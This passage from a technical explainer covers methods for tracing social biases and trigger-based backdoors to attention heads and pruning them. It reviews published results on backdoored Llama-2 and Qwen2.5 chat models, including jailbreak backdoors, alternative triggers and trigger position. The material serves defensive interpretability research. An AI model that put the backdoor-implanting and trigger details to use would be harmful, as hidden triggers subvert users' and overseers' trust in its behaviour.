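The exponent, one over the number of tokens in the reply, turns the probability of the whole reply into an average probability per token. If a four-token reply has a probability of 0.0016 on the clean prompt and 0.0081 after patching, the fourth roots are 0.2 and 0.3, and the head scores the difference, 0.1. The final score is the average over many clean prompts.

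Yu and colleagues used 96 triggered prompts for the averages and 1,000 clean prompts for the scores. Scoring all 1,024 heads of Llama-2-7B on every clean prompt takes just over a million runs. Measuring the attack success rate (ASR) instead would take far more computation, because the model would have to generate each reply one token at a time. Computing the probability of a known reply takes a single run, whatever the reply's length.

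A high score shows that a head's output can push the model towards the backdoor reply, but not that the backdoor needs that head. The follow-up ablation tests whether it does. The score can also miss heads that only have an effect in combination. Averaging over prompts removes any information that varies between them, and recording outputs at the last token may miss a head that acts at the trigger.

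For a fine-tuned model, the model before fine-tuning offers another source of outputs. A researcher runs both models on the same prompt, copies one head's output from the original into the fine-tuned model, and measures how much of the bias disappears:

$$s(h) = M(\text{fine-tuned}) - M(\text{fine-tuned, with } h \text{ from the original})$$

Here $M$ is any measure of the bias, such as the difference between the logits of a biased and an unbiased answer. Patching in a head's output from the original model tests whether the bias depends on the change in that output, whereas removing the head tests whether the bias depends on the output at all. If a head's output is the same in both models, patching it has no effect, even if removing the head would eliminate the bias. A head can also score highly even if fine-tuning didn't change its weights, because changes in earlier layers altered its input.

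The method assumes that a direction in the residual stream means the same thing in both models. This is plausible after a small LoRA update, which leaves the original weights frozen, but less certain after full fine-tuning.

### Building a set one head at a time

Scores for single heads don't show which heads to remove together. A greedy search partly solves this problem by removing the head with the largest effect, rescoring all the remaining heads in the altered model, and repeating until no further removal helps. The same procedure works for patching heads instead of removing them.

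To avoid breaking the model, the search can also test an unrelated ability at each step and reject any head whose removal lowers that ability by more than a set limit. The limit has to suit the model, because one that is too strict will reject nearly every head.

In an invented model with four heads, the bias is the logit of the biased answer minus the logit of the unbiased one:

- Head A adds nothing directly, but finds the name of a group and supplies it to head B.
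- Head B adds 3 to the bias if it receives the name and 1 if it doesn't.
- Head C adds 1.5, whatever the others do.
- Head D adds 4, but a later neuron subtracts 3.5 whenever D is present.

The intact model has a bias of 3 + 1.5 + 4 − 3.5 = 5. The table gives each head's direct contribution, then how much the bias falls when that head is removed, first from the intact model and then at later steps of the greedy search.

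| Head | Adds directly | Fall when removed alone | Fall once B is gone | Fall once B and C are gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3 | | |
| C | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | |
| D | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The three methods produce three different rankings:

| Method | Ranking | Bias left after removing the top two |
|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | D, B, C, A | 1.5 |
| Leave-one-out | B, A, C, D | 2 |
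| Greedy search | B, C, D, A | 0.5 |

Direct logit attribution ranks D first because it ignores the neuron that cancels most of D's contribution, and ranks A last because A acts only through B. Leave-one-out correctly measures the effect of removing either head alone. But its top two heads, A and B, belong to the same chain, so removing A has no further effect once B is removed. The greedy search detects this at its second step and selects C instead. A gradient score would match leave-one-out here, because the bias changes linearly as any single mask is lowered.

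Greedy search can still miss redundant heads. If C had a perfect backup, the search might stop before it removed both.

### Learning a mask or searching with a surrogate

The masks can also be trained, as Voita and colleagues did for translation models. Joniak and Aizawa (2022), in *Gender Biases and Where to Find Them*, adapted movement pruning to do this in BERT. They attached a trainable number $S_h$ to each head and kept the head only if $\sigma(S_h)$ exceeded a threshold $\tau$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 0.5, a head with $S_h = 0.4$ would be kept and one with $S_h = -0.4$ would be removed.

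Joniak and Aizawa froze the model's own weights and trained only these numbers, using Kaneko and Bollegala's objective for removing gender bias. The objective penalises similarity between the vectors of gendered words, such as "man", and stereotyped words, such as "doctor". It also penalises straying too far from the original model. In the version that removes whole heads, the mask covers only the matrix that produces a head's values, which is enough to leave the head with nothing useful to average. They also tried pruning small square blocks within the head's matrices, which can alter a head without removing it.

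Training may prune heads that have no effect on the objective, so its success after pruning a head doesn't show that the head contained bias, although some researchers suggest it does. The result also depends on the objective. Across four versions of it, the number of whole heads pruned ranged from 58 to 93 of BERT's 144. Kadem and Zheng warn more generally that learned masks depend on the training procedure and on how strongly it favours removing heads.

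Dasu and colleagues instead search through sets of heads, using small neural networks as surrogates for the language model. They first prune random sets of heads from the real model and measure the resulting bias and perplexity. For Llama-2-7B, they did this 27,493 times. They then train two surrogates to predict these measurements from a list of 1,024 ones and zeros that shows whether each head is pruned.

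The search itself uses simulated annealing. It starts with a random set, adds or removes one head at a time, and uses the surrogates to calculate a cost for each new set $s$:

$$\text{cost}(s) = \epsilon \cdot \text{bias}(s) + (1 - \epsilon) \cdot \text{perplexity}(s)$$

The weight $\epsilon$ sets the balance between the two aims. The search always accepts a change that lowers the objective $E$. It accepts one that raises $E$ by $\Delta E$ with probability $e^{-\Delta E / T}$, where the temperature $T$ falls over time. If $\Delta E$ and $T$ are both 0.1, the probability is about 37 per cent. Accepting some worse sets early lets the search escape from a set that no single change can improve, where a greedy search would stop. At the end, the researchers prune the best set from the real model and measure it again.

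A surrogate prediction takes about 0.34 milliseconds, so the three-hour search can examine roughly 32 million sets. Dasu and colleagues calculate that this is more than two million times faster than running Llama-2-7B for each set. That comparison excludes the 27,493 measurements needed to train the surrogates. To reduce the computation for those measurements, the researchers used only a tenth to a fifth of the prompts each time, keeping the proportion of prompts about each group the same.

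The surrogates learned from sets that contained at most 10 to 20 per cent of the heads, so their predictions may fail for larger sets. The cost function needs both its terms, because meaningless text counts as unbiased. When the researchers searched on bias alone in GPT-Neo-125M, the perplexity of the pruned model rose to about 20 million, compared with 42 when they used both terms. The search returns a set of heads but doesn't show which of them caused the improvement.

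The next table compares the costs for Llama-2-7B. One evaluation means measuring the behaviour once on a whole set of prompts.

| Method | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | 1 |
| Gradient score | 1, plus a backward pass |
| Removing or patching one head at a time | 1,025 |
| Surrogate search | 27,493, on samples of the bias prompts |
| Greedy search for 32 heads | 32,273 |

### Readable information and causal effects

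A linear probe tests whether information can be read from a head's output. The researcher records the head's output $r_h$ on prompts that produce the bias and prompts that don't, then trains a classifier to tell the two apart:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot r_h + c)$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability that the prompt produces the bias, and $w$ and $c$ are learned. The head's score is the classifier's accuracy on prompts it has not seen. One run per prompt records every head, and training a small classifier for each is cheap.

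A probe's high accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. If a head copies a country's name, a probe on that head may identify every prompt about that country, even if the stereotype reaches the answer through other parts of the model. Yu and colleagues used nonlinear probes on the state of a whole layer rather than on single heads. From the first layer onwards, the probes told triggered prompts from clean ones with at least 90 per cent accuracy. Since the trigger is part of the prompt, this shows only that information about it had reached the place where they measured. It doesn't show which heads turn that information into the backdoor reply.

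A head can also affect biased answers without containing readable information about the bias. Suppose it produces the same output on every prompt, and later layers depend on that output to produce a coherent answer. A probe on this head would do no better than guessing, but removing the head would change all the answers, including the biased ones.

Inspecting attention weights, like probing, leaves the model unchanged. Kadem and Zheng describe earlier experiments in which very different attention patterns led to identical predictions, so researchers can't establish what the model relies on from the weights alone. Direct logit attribution is more closely tied to behaviour because it measures what a head adds to the answer, but it also leaves the model unchanged. In the four-head example, it gave the highest score to a head whose removal had little effect.

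Removing or patching a head tests its causal effect, and a gradient estimates that effect for small changes. But a large effect doesn't mean the head is specific to the bias. Kadem and Zheng point out that one head may take part in several unrelated functions, and removing it disrupts them all.

### Choosing and testing heads on the same data

Selecting heads by their scores and then reporting those same scores as the result is circular. Suppose none of the 1,024 heads in a model affects its bias, and the leave-one-out scores are random noise around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01. The 20 highest scores will still average about 0.024, so those heads will appear to increase the bias. Scoring the same 20 heads on new prompts should bring their average down to about zero.

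Michel and colleagues provide a possible example from real data. They cut one layer of their translation model to a single head. The model's score fell by 18.89 BLEU points when they chose the head using one text and tested the model on another, and by 13.56 points when they used the same text for both. The two results came from different test texts, which may account for some of the gap.

Testing on held-out prompts helps avoid selecting heads that scored well by luck. Zayed and colleagues score heads on 20 per cent of their prompts and test the pruned model on the other 80 per cent. Settings such as the share of protected heads also have to be chosen using only the first group, since the best of many settings may also have done well by luck.

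A second measure that works differently can expose flaws in the first that new prompts don't. If a toxicity classifier rates gibberish as low in toxicity, heads whose removal produces gibberish will look like sources of bias on any set of prompts. Heads chosen for their effect on the first token may change only how an answer begins. The model could replace "aggressive" with "often aggressive" and keep the stereotype.

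Islam and colleagues choose heads using logits on their 100 short questions, then test the altered model with different prompts and a different measure. The 92 hand-written test prompts ask for longer text in 18 styles and name real countries instead of the trained token. Another language model rates how stereotyped each response is, from 0 to 3.

The researchers also checked the judge by asking people which response was more stereotyped in 400 pairs where the judge had given the two responses different ratings. When people chose one of the two, the judge agreed with them 88 per cent of the time. However, the sample left out pairs that the judge had rated equally, so it can't show how often the judge gave equal ratings to responses that people would have told apart.

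## How is a pruning curve measured?

Once researchers have ranked the heads, they can remove them in steps and test the model after each one. A pruning curve plots the strength of the bias against the number of heads removed. A second curve, for general ability, shows whether the bias disappeared before the model stopped working. The shape of both curves depends on choices such as the order of removal and what replaces a removed head's output.

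### Scoring the trait and the model's ability

Researchers run the same behavioural test on the model before fine-tuning, on the biased model and on each pruned version of the biased model. If the three scores are $T_{\text{pre}}$, $T_{\text{biased}}$ and, after $k$ heads are gone, $T_k$, then

$$\text{trait retention} = \frac{T_k - T_{\text{pre}}}{T_{\text{biased}} - T_{\text{pre}}}$$

Suppose 10 per cent of a model's answers were stereotyped before fine-tuning, 70 per cent afterwards, and 40 per cent after pruning. Trait retention is (40 − 10) / (70 − 10), or 50 per cent. At zero retention, 10 per cent of the model's answers are still stereotyped, as they were before fine-tuning. Retention can rise above 100 per cent if the removed heads were suppressing the bias, and it can become negative if the pruned model gives fewer stereotyped answers than the original.

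The retention ratio is unreliable when fine-tuning had little effect. If fine-tuning raised the score only from 10 to 15 per cent, a random fluctuation of one percentage point in the score changes retention by 20 percentage points. Biases learned in pre-training have no $T_{\text{pre}}$, so researchers have to plot the raw score instead.

Pruning may also change answers that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. Researchers can check this by removing the same heads from the original model. If its score falls from 10 to 4 per cent, some of the drop in the biased model is probably also unrelated to the fine-tuning.

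A score that only counts biased answers, such as attack success rate, can hide a gradual weakening of the bias. Suppose a model gives the biased answer whenever its logit is higher than that of the unbiased one. Pruning could shrink the difference from 5 to 1 without changing any answers, and pruning a few more heads could then change them all. Plotting the logit difference as well would show the decline.

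Ability needs a different zero point, because a model that has lost all its knowledge can still guess. On a multiple-choice test with accuracy $C$,

$$\text{capability retention} = \frac{C_k - C_{\text{chance}}}{C_{\text{biased}} - C_{\text{chance}}}$$

On a question with four options, guessing gives 25 per cent accuracy. If pruning lowers accuracy from 75 to 50 per cent, the model has kept half of its ability above chance. Dividing 50 by 75 would give 67 per cent, but by that measure a model that only guessed would keep a third of its ability. The baseline is the biased model before pruning, since fine-tuning may already have reduced ability.

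Capability retention can also be negative. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, gave Llama-3.1-70B puzzles such as completing the pattern AAABAAA, with four possible answers. The intact model solved 71.5 per cent. After they zeroed 800 of its 5,120 heads, those that contributed most to correct answers, it solved none, presumably because it had stopped naming any of the options. That is a capability retention of −54 per cent.

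The ability test should resemble the bias test. A model may still answer multiple-choice questions correctly when it can no longer write a coherent paragraph, so a multiple-choice test is a poor check when bias is measured in paragraphs. In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, an audit of methods that trace social bias to heads, Alam (2026) points out that such studies measure ability and bias on different text. He recommends checking the quality of the responses scored for bias. He also leaves responses he can't classify out of the score and reports their number separately, because counting broken text as fair would make damage to the model look like a reduction in bias.

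### Intervals around each point

Each point on the curve comes from a limited number of prompts. If 68 of 200 answers are biased, the score is 34 per cent, with a 95 per cent Wilson interval of 28 to 41 per cent. Alam uses the same kind of interval for proportions. With reference scores of 10 and 70 per cent, trait retention is 40 per cent, with an interval of 30 to 51 per cent.

That interval is too narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty in the two reference scores, which a bootstrap includes. The researcher draws 200 prompts at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and calculates retention from all three models' answers to those prompts. After doing this thousands of times, the researcher takes the middle 95 per cent of the results as the interval.

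Using the same prompts throughout also allows a more sensitive test of whether a removal had any effect, based only on the prompts whose verdict changed. In one of Alam's comparisons, eight verdicts changed in one direction and none in the other. If both directions were equally likely, the probability of a split this one-sided would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or about 0.008.

### Nested sets and the size of each step

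The sets of removed heads should be nested, so that the set of 16 includes all the heads in the set of 8. The change between those two points is then the effect of removing 8 more heads from a model that already lacks the first 8. If researchers searched separately for the best set of each size, the sets might have few heads in common, and the difference between two points would not measure the effect of removing additional heads. Even with nested sets, the curve can rise in places, because some heads oppose the bias and removing them strengthens it.

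Pruning many heads at each step can hide where a drop occurs. Michel and colleagues removed a tenth of the heads at a time, which would be about 78 heads in Qwen2.5-7B. A bias that depends on 24 heads could vanish within the first step, and the curve would not show whether it took 5 heads or 78. Small steps at the start and larger ones later can locate an early drop without hundreds of tests.

### Ranking once or after every removal

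The simplest procedure ranks all heads once, in the intact model. The alternative is to re-rank the remaining heads after each removal, as a greedy search does.

In *Greedy-Gnorm*, Guo and Sheridan (2026) tested such a procedure on BERT and three related models. For each head, they measured how strongly the model's output responds to small changes in the query, key and value weights, and multiplied the three results to get a score. They removed the head with the lowest score, recalculated the scores for the rest, and repeated the process. With about a fifth of its heads left, BERT classified 90.08 per cent of financial texts correctly, compared with 96.82 per cent before pruning.

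The re-ranking method did better in all four models than a fixed ranking by attention entropy, a measure of how widely a head spreads its attention. However, the two methods also use different scores, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from re-ranking. Guo and Sheridan did find that removing one head changed the gradients in other layers. Isolating the effect of re-ranking would require using the same score with and without it.

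Re-ranking takes much more computation than ranking once. Measuring the effect of removing each head individually takes 784 evaluations for one ranking of Qwen2.5-7B, but 307,720 if researchers rank the remaining heads again after every removal until none remain. A compromise is to rank again after every eight removals, which takes eight rankings and 6,048 evaluations to remove 64 heads.

Each new ranking is also another chance to pick heads that scored well by luck, so it matters even more to rank the heads on one set of prompts and plot the curve on another.

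### Which heads go first

Pruning can start with the most important heads, to test whether they are necessary for the bias, or with the least important, to test how many heads are dispensable.

Suppose removing the 12 most important heads halves a bias, but removing the 300 least important instead leaves it above 90 per cent of its original level. The first curve shows that some of the 12 are necessary, and the second shows that the bias can persist with all 300 removed at once.

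When pruning starts with the least important heads, the ranking has to account for ability as well as bias. Otherwise, pruning may remove heads that are essential for grammar early, and the bias will disappear along with readable text. The curve would then greatly overstate how many heads the bias depends on.

Pruning heads in both ranked and reverse order also tests the ranking. When Guo and Sheridan removed the highest-scoring heads first, accuracy collapsed early. When they reversed the entropy ranking, accuracy fell more slowly and erratically, which suggests that entropy is a weaker guide to importance.

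### Zero, mean and resampled replacement

The rest of the network expects some output from every head, so "removing" a head means choosing a replacement value. A head's output on input $x$ can be split into its average and its variation around that average:

$$r_h(x) = \mu_h + \delta_h(x)$$

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses this split to explain why methods disagree. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation keeps $\mu_h$ and removes $\delta_h(x)$. Resampled replacement substitutes the head's output on another prompt, which is a real output in the wrong context. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists another option, optimal ablation, which replaces the head's output with the constant that least harms the model's predictions.

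Zero ablation can make a head look important when it only adds a constant. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) gives the example of a head that adds 100 to the residual stream whatever the input. Later layers have adapted to that 100, so removing it could badly damage performance even though the head passes on no information. In a small model trained to continue number sequences, replacing the first layer's head outputs with their averages raised the error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, which suggests that variation in those outputs mattered little.

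Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared replacement values. They replaced a randomly chosen half of the individual numbers in the heads' outputs, across all layers. The table shows how often two models then predicted the next token correctly. "Most common value" means the value each number takes most often, and the resampled values came from three kinds of random or generated text.

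| Replacement | OPT-1.3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 55.1% | 60.1% |
| Most common value | 44.5% | 51.3% |
| Mean | 42.4% | 49.7% |
| Zero | 41.8% | 48.0% |
| Resampled | 26.0–29.9% | 17.9–27.0% |

Replacing these numbers with their mean gave similar results to replacing them with zero, because most of them vary around zero. In OPT, the two methods differed by less than the spread across three random selections. Resampling did far more damage, probably because it inserted misleading values from unrelated text. These averages cover thousands of numbers, but single heads can behave very differently.

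In an experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the two methods gave contradictory answers about which head drives a particular signal. The signal was a feature that a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to break the residual stream into simpler parts, had found after layer 12. It became active when a word or phrase occurred for the second time. The researcher removed heads of layer 12 one at a time on 2,000 sequences with repeated tokens and measured the change in the feature's activity:

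| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Zero ablation identifies head 3 as the driver of the feature, but mean ablation identifies no head. None of the mean replacements lowered the feature's activity, and the largest change was a rise when head 2 was replaced. The two methods agreed on another feature, which responded to parallel phrasing. Its activity fell by about 30 per cent when head 6 was ablated by either method. The percentages come from one run on one layer, so their exact size is uncertain.

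The mean-ablation result doesn't rule out head 3 either. The averages came from the same sequences, all of which contained a repetition. If head 3 adds roughly the same signal whenever something repeats, its average includes some of that signal, and mean ablation would put it back.

The same problem affects trained biases that appear on every prompt. Suppose fine-tuning made a head add 3 to the logit of the biased answer on every question. Its average contribution is 3, so mean ablation changes nothing and the head looks irrelevant, while zero ablation removes the 3. If the same head added 0.5 on average before fine-tuning, substituting that earlier average would remove the 2.5 that fine-tuning added. Researchers therefore need to report which prompts and model their averages came from.

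The choice also affects how many heads a behaviour seems to need. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that its pruned models needed more components to perform well under zero ablation than under mean ablation. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) repeated its tests of head sets using zero ablation and got more variable results. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, keeping only a group of heads with scores near zero could preserve much of the model's accuracy, although removing that group did much less harm than removing the supposedly important heads.

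Zero ablation is the closest match to permanently deleting a head. Mean ablation is a better test of whether the bias depends on information the head gathers from each prompt. In *Thinking Sparks!*, the practical versions of mean ablation often failed to separate important groups of heads from unimportant ones, so mean ablation isn't always more informative. If both methods produce similar curves, the result doesn't depend on which one is used.

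### Masking every token and removing the whole head

A head acts at every token of the prompt and of the answer. If researchers mask it only at the last prompt token, later layers can still use what it wrote at earlier tokens, and the head is fully active again when the model writes the second word of its answer. Alam found that masking only the final prompt position removed almost nothing, so he masks heads at every decoding position.

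Partial removal multiplies a head's output by a number such as 0.5 instead of 0. Halving a head's output need not have half the effect of removing it. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, tried both on heads that influence whether a model complies with harmful requests hidden in a role-play prompt. Multiplying the outputs by 0.5, 1.5 or 2 changed compliance only weakly and inconsistently, even for heads whose complete removal had a clear effect. A curve made by gradually scaling heads down therefore can't replace one made by removing them.

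*Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (2026) uses a more selective method. It subtracts only the part of each head's output that lies along four directions associated with bias, in case the head also does useful work. A curve made this way measures dependence on those directions rather than on whole heads.

### Checking that the mask worked

If a programming error leaves every head in place, the trait curve is perfectly flat, as it would be if the bias didn't depend on the heads meant to be removed. This happened to Alam when the masking code became detached from the model without raising an error. He now requires two signs that masking has had an effect before each experiment.

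One is a difference in the probabilities of the next token, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the intact model's probabilities $P$ and the masked model's probabilities $Q$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

The sum runs over all tokens $t$, and the result is zero if masking leaves the probabilities unchanged. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 before masking and 0.5 each afterwards, the divergence is about 0.02. Alam requires a divergence above 0.0001, and reports values between 0.006 and 0.211 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.075 for Llama-3.1-8B.

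The other sign is a difference in the generated text when the model always picks the most probable token. With random sampling, the text could differ between runs anyway. Alam confirmed that all 24 repeated responses were identical before relying on this check.

Both checks show that the mask did something, but it might still have removed the wrong head. Zero ablation allows a stricter check. An attention layer's output is a sum over its heads, so the output of the first masked layer should change by exactly the removed heads' terms, $W_O^h r_h$. Another check is that all removal orders must give the same score once every head is gone.

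### Matched random controls

Removing 32 heads may weaken a bias simply because the model has 32 fewer heads. Random controls, which remove the same number of randomly chosen heads, estimate this general effect. They can also show that heads matter less than they seem to. When Pinier and colleagues removed 800 heads that attend mainly to the symbol that stands out in a pattern, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 71.5 to 63.5 per cent. Removing 800 random heads typically lowered it to below 50 per cent, so the targeted heads mattered less to accuracy than a typical random set.

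Pinier and colleagues matched their controls for the number of heads but not for the heads' layers. If heads in some layers matter more than heads in others, such controls mix the effect of the layer with the effect of the particular heads. Alam avoids this by replacing each selected head with a random one from the same layer, and repeats the draw ten times. To extend this to a whole curve, researchers can replace every head in the ranking this way and remove the replacements in the same order. Each draw then gives a control curve in which each set of removed heads contains the previous one.

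The controls apply only to the ranking they match. When Alam selected heads in Qwen2.5-7B by a variant of the same method, the average layer of the selected heads fell from 15.8 to 11.5, and he did not reuse the earlier controls. Matching also becomes difficult late in the curve. If the ranking has removed 20 of the 28 heads in one layer, only eight others remain, so the controls must include some of the same heads.

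Ten controls give a rough range. If the selected heads were no different from random ones, they would have a 1 in 11 chance of giving the lowest score. Nineteen controls would reduce that chance to 1 in 20. A score far below all ten controls is stronger evidence than one just below the lowest.

### A worked example

Suppose researchers fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B until 70 per cent of its answers to 200 test prompts express a stereotype, up from 10 per cent. The fine-tuned model answers 75 per cent of 400 four-option questions correctly. The researchers rank the attention heads by importance once, using separate prompts, then remove them from most to least important by zeroing them at every token. All figures in the table are invented. The ranges show the lowest and highest results from ten matched random controls.

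| Heads removed | Biased answers | Trait retention | Trait, random | Accuracy | Capability retention | Capability, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 100% | | 75% | 100% | |
| 8 | 52% | 70% | 94–102% | 74% | 98% | 96–101% |
| 16 | 34% | 40% | 88–103% | 72% | 94% | 92–100% |
| 32 | 22% | 20% | 71–97% | 62% | 74% | 80–96% |
| 64 | 13% | 5% | 28–82% | 40% | 30% | 42–78% |

After 8 removals, the bias is already well below its level in every control, while ability is still within the range seen with random removals. The evidence is clearest after 16, when 40 per cent of the bias remains, compared with at least 88 per cent in the controls, and ability is still within that range. The bias therefore depends more on some of these 16 heads than on typical heads in the same layers, though part of it remains without them.

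With 32 heads removed, the trait falls to 20 per cent, but capability retention is 74 per cent, now below the lowest control. The newly removed heads also contribute to general capability, so part of the further drop in bias may come from damage to the model.

The stereotype has almost gone in the last row, but this row is the weakest evidence. Accuracy is only 15 points above chance, and the controls vary widely. One random set of 64 heads left 82 per cent of the bias and another left 28 per cent. With a single control, the researchers could have drawn either set, and Alam measured a wide range in real models too. They would have to read the model's answers before concluding anything from this row.

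The table does not show that the other 720 heads are unnecessary for the bias. Testing that requires measuring a second curve, pruning the least important heads first.

### Reducing the curve to one number

Researchers often want a single figure to compare models or methods, such as the number of heads that must be removed to halve the bias. In the example, retention falls past 50 per cent between 8 and 16 removals, and a straight line between those points puts the crossing at about 13 heads. This figure does not measure ability, so a method that quickly wrecks the model would also get a low figure. It also does not show what happens to the remaining half of the bias, which might disappear with the next five heads or survive the removal of hundreds.

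The area under the curve uses every point. Joining the points with straight lines and dividing the area under them by the number of heads removed gives the average retention. Up to 64 heads, this is 31 per cent for the trait and 71 per cent for capability. The average depends on where the curve ends. Up to 32 heads, it is 50 per cent for the trait.

An average over the whole curve can also hide large differences in parts of it. *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) ranked heads by their average contribution over many random combinations of heads, and compared this ranking with Michel and colleagues' gradient ranking. Its ranking was ahead by only 0.6 points on average, but by 12.2 points with 56 per cent of the heads removed, and it was behind with more than 80 per cent removed.

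A third option is the gap between capability retention and trait retention. In the example, the gap is 28 points with 8 heads removed, 54 with either 16 or 32 removed, and 25 with 64 removed. By this measure, removing 16 heads and removing 32 are equally good, although the model keeps 94 per cent of its capability with 16 removed and only 74 per cent with 32. A report of the gap should therefore include both retention values.

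Some studies report only the largest gap. *Dissecting Language Models* (2024) tested pruning meant to remove coding ability while preserving general text prediction. Over 20 pruning steps, the largest gap between the losses in coding and text-prediction accuracy was 15.1 to 18.9 points when the method removed whole heads, and 35.0 to 37.6 points when it removed smaller units within them. The largest of 20 noisy measurements will usually be higher than the true gap at that step, unless researchers choose the step on one set of prompts and measure the gap on another.

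## Does removing heads remove a behaviour tied to a trigger?

Removing a few dozen attention heads greatly weakens some backdoors in models with about 7 billion parameters, but leaves others almost intact. Backdoors are a cleaner test than most trained biases because researchers can switch the behaviour on or off with the trigger. In the six models that Yu and colleagues trained, the backdoor never appeared without its trigger, so dividing the attack success rate (ASR) after a removal by the ASR before it gives a good estimate of trait retention.

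### Six backdoored models and up to 32 heads

Yu and colleagues report that removing about 3 per cent of a model's heads cuts the attack success rate (ASR) by more than 90 per cent. Yu, Zhou and colleagues repeat the claim in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, the version they presented as a poster at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference. The detailed results support the claim for only two of the six models.

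Each of the six models is a chat model, either Llama-2-7B-chat or Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with one of three backdoors. The backdoors change a news label, produce a fixed refusal, or make the model comply with harmful requests (a jailbreak). The researchers trained each model with LoRA on every attention and feed-forward matrix, for 16 passes through its 1,000 examples. They then ranked the heads by causal indirect effect, the patching score described earlier, zeroed the highest-ranked ones, and measured ASR on triggered inputs.

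| Model and backdoor | No heads removed | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | Cut in ASR at 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, changed label | 100.0% | 98.4% | 95.2% | 29.0% | 9.7% | 90% |
| Llama-2, fixed refusal | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 69.5% | 30% |
| Llama-2, jailbreak | 75.8% | 39.8% | 11.7% | 7.8% | 3.5% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5, changed label | 91.9% | 90.3% | 85.5% | 59.7% | 30.6% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5, fixed refusal | 100.0% | 88.3% | 87.5% | 82.4% | 90.6% | 9% |
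| Qwen2.5, jailbreak | 78.9% | 73.4% | 77.3% | 66.8% | 54.3% | 31% |

Only the changed-label and jailbreak backdoors in Llama-2 reach a cut of 90 per cent. No backdoor in Qwen2.5 does, even though 32 heads are a larger share of that model (4.1 per cent of its 784 heads, compared with 3.1 per cent of Llama-2's 1,024).

The curves also have different shapes. Removing one head lowered the ASR of Llama-2's jailbreak from 75.8 to 60.9 per cent, and removing more lowered it further. In the same model, the ASR for the changed label barely changed when the first eight heads were removed, then collapsed when the next eight were. Those later heads may matter more than their rank suggests. Alternatively, removing the first eight may have weakened the preference for the wrong label without reversing it, which ASR doesn't measure.

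The study has no random control for these removals, so it doesn't show how much ASR would fall after removing 32 other heads from the same layers. It also doesn't test whether the models could still do other tasks without these heads.

### What counts as a successful attack

Each of the three backdoors has its own definition of success, and under each definition, some other change in the model can be mistaken for the loss of the backdoor.

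For the changed label, an attack succeeds when the model labels a triggered sports article "World". (The main text of the paper describes the change in the opposite direction, but its worked example and its definition of ASR both use this one.) Any other answer, including "Business" or broken text, counts as a failure. The sample also seems small. Yu and colleagues report 256 test inputs, but every percentage for this backdoor matches a whole number out of 62, perhaps because only about a quarter of the articles were about sport. The final 9.7 per cent for Llama-2 would then be 6 articles out of 62, with a 95 per cent interval of about 5 to 20 per cent, so the true cut could be nearer 80 per cent than 90.

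For the jailbreak, an attack counts as successful when the answer to a harmful request contains none of the phrases on a list of common refusals. Broken text would therefore count as a success, so damage to the model can't easily explain the fall to 3.5 per cent. With 32 heads removed, Llama-2 used a refusal phrase in answering 247 of 256 triggered requests. Refusing is the right response to a harmful request, but a model that had started refusing everything would score just as well. Telling the two apart requires testing harmless requests too.

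The definition of a successful attack is strictest for the fixed refusal, where the answer must contain the exact sentence "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." A model that refuses in slightly different words counts as no longer having the behaviour.

Testing only the original trigger can also miss part of a backdoor. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, implanted jailbreak backdoors in the same two chat models and made ten alternative triggers for each attack. Some of these also produced harmful answers. The trigger's position mattered in some cases. One attack on Llama-2 succeeded on 33 of 50 requests with the trigger at the start, but on only 9 with it at the end.

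### Refusals in other words

In May 2026, an independent researcher repeated the fixed-refusal experiment on both models, using the original code. The original tests had reused prompts from the fine-tuning data, so the researcher added 256 new prompts from the same collection of everyday instructions. By the original definition of ASR, the results were similar:

| Model and test | No heads removed | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
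|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, original study | 100.0% | 88.3% | 87.5% | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| Qwen2.5, repeated on fine-tuning prompts | 100.0% | 91.0% | 89.8% | 93.8% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5, new prompts | 99.2% | 84.4% | 82.8% | 84.8% | 74.2% |
| Llama-2, original study | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 69.5% |
| Llama-2, new prompts | 99.6% | 99.6% | 98.8% | 98.1% | 65.2% |

When the number of removed heads went from 16 to 32, Qwen2.5's ASR rose in the original study but fell in the repetition. The rise therefore probably came from one training run, and differences of about ten points between these curves mean little.

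The researcher then had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, grade the models' answers. The researcher gave it all the answers to a prompt together so that it would grade similar answers alike. A "good" answer was appropriate and accurate. A "strange" one answered properly but added something irrelevant or had small typos. A "wrong" one contained a falsehood, missed the question or ignored part of the instruction. The fourth grade was for refusals, including made-up excuses.

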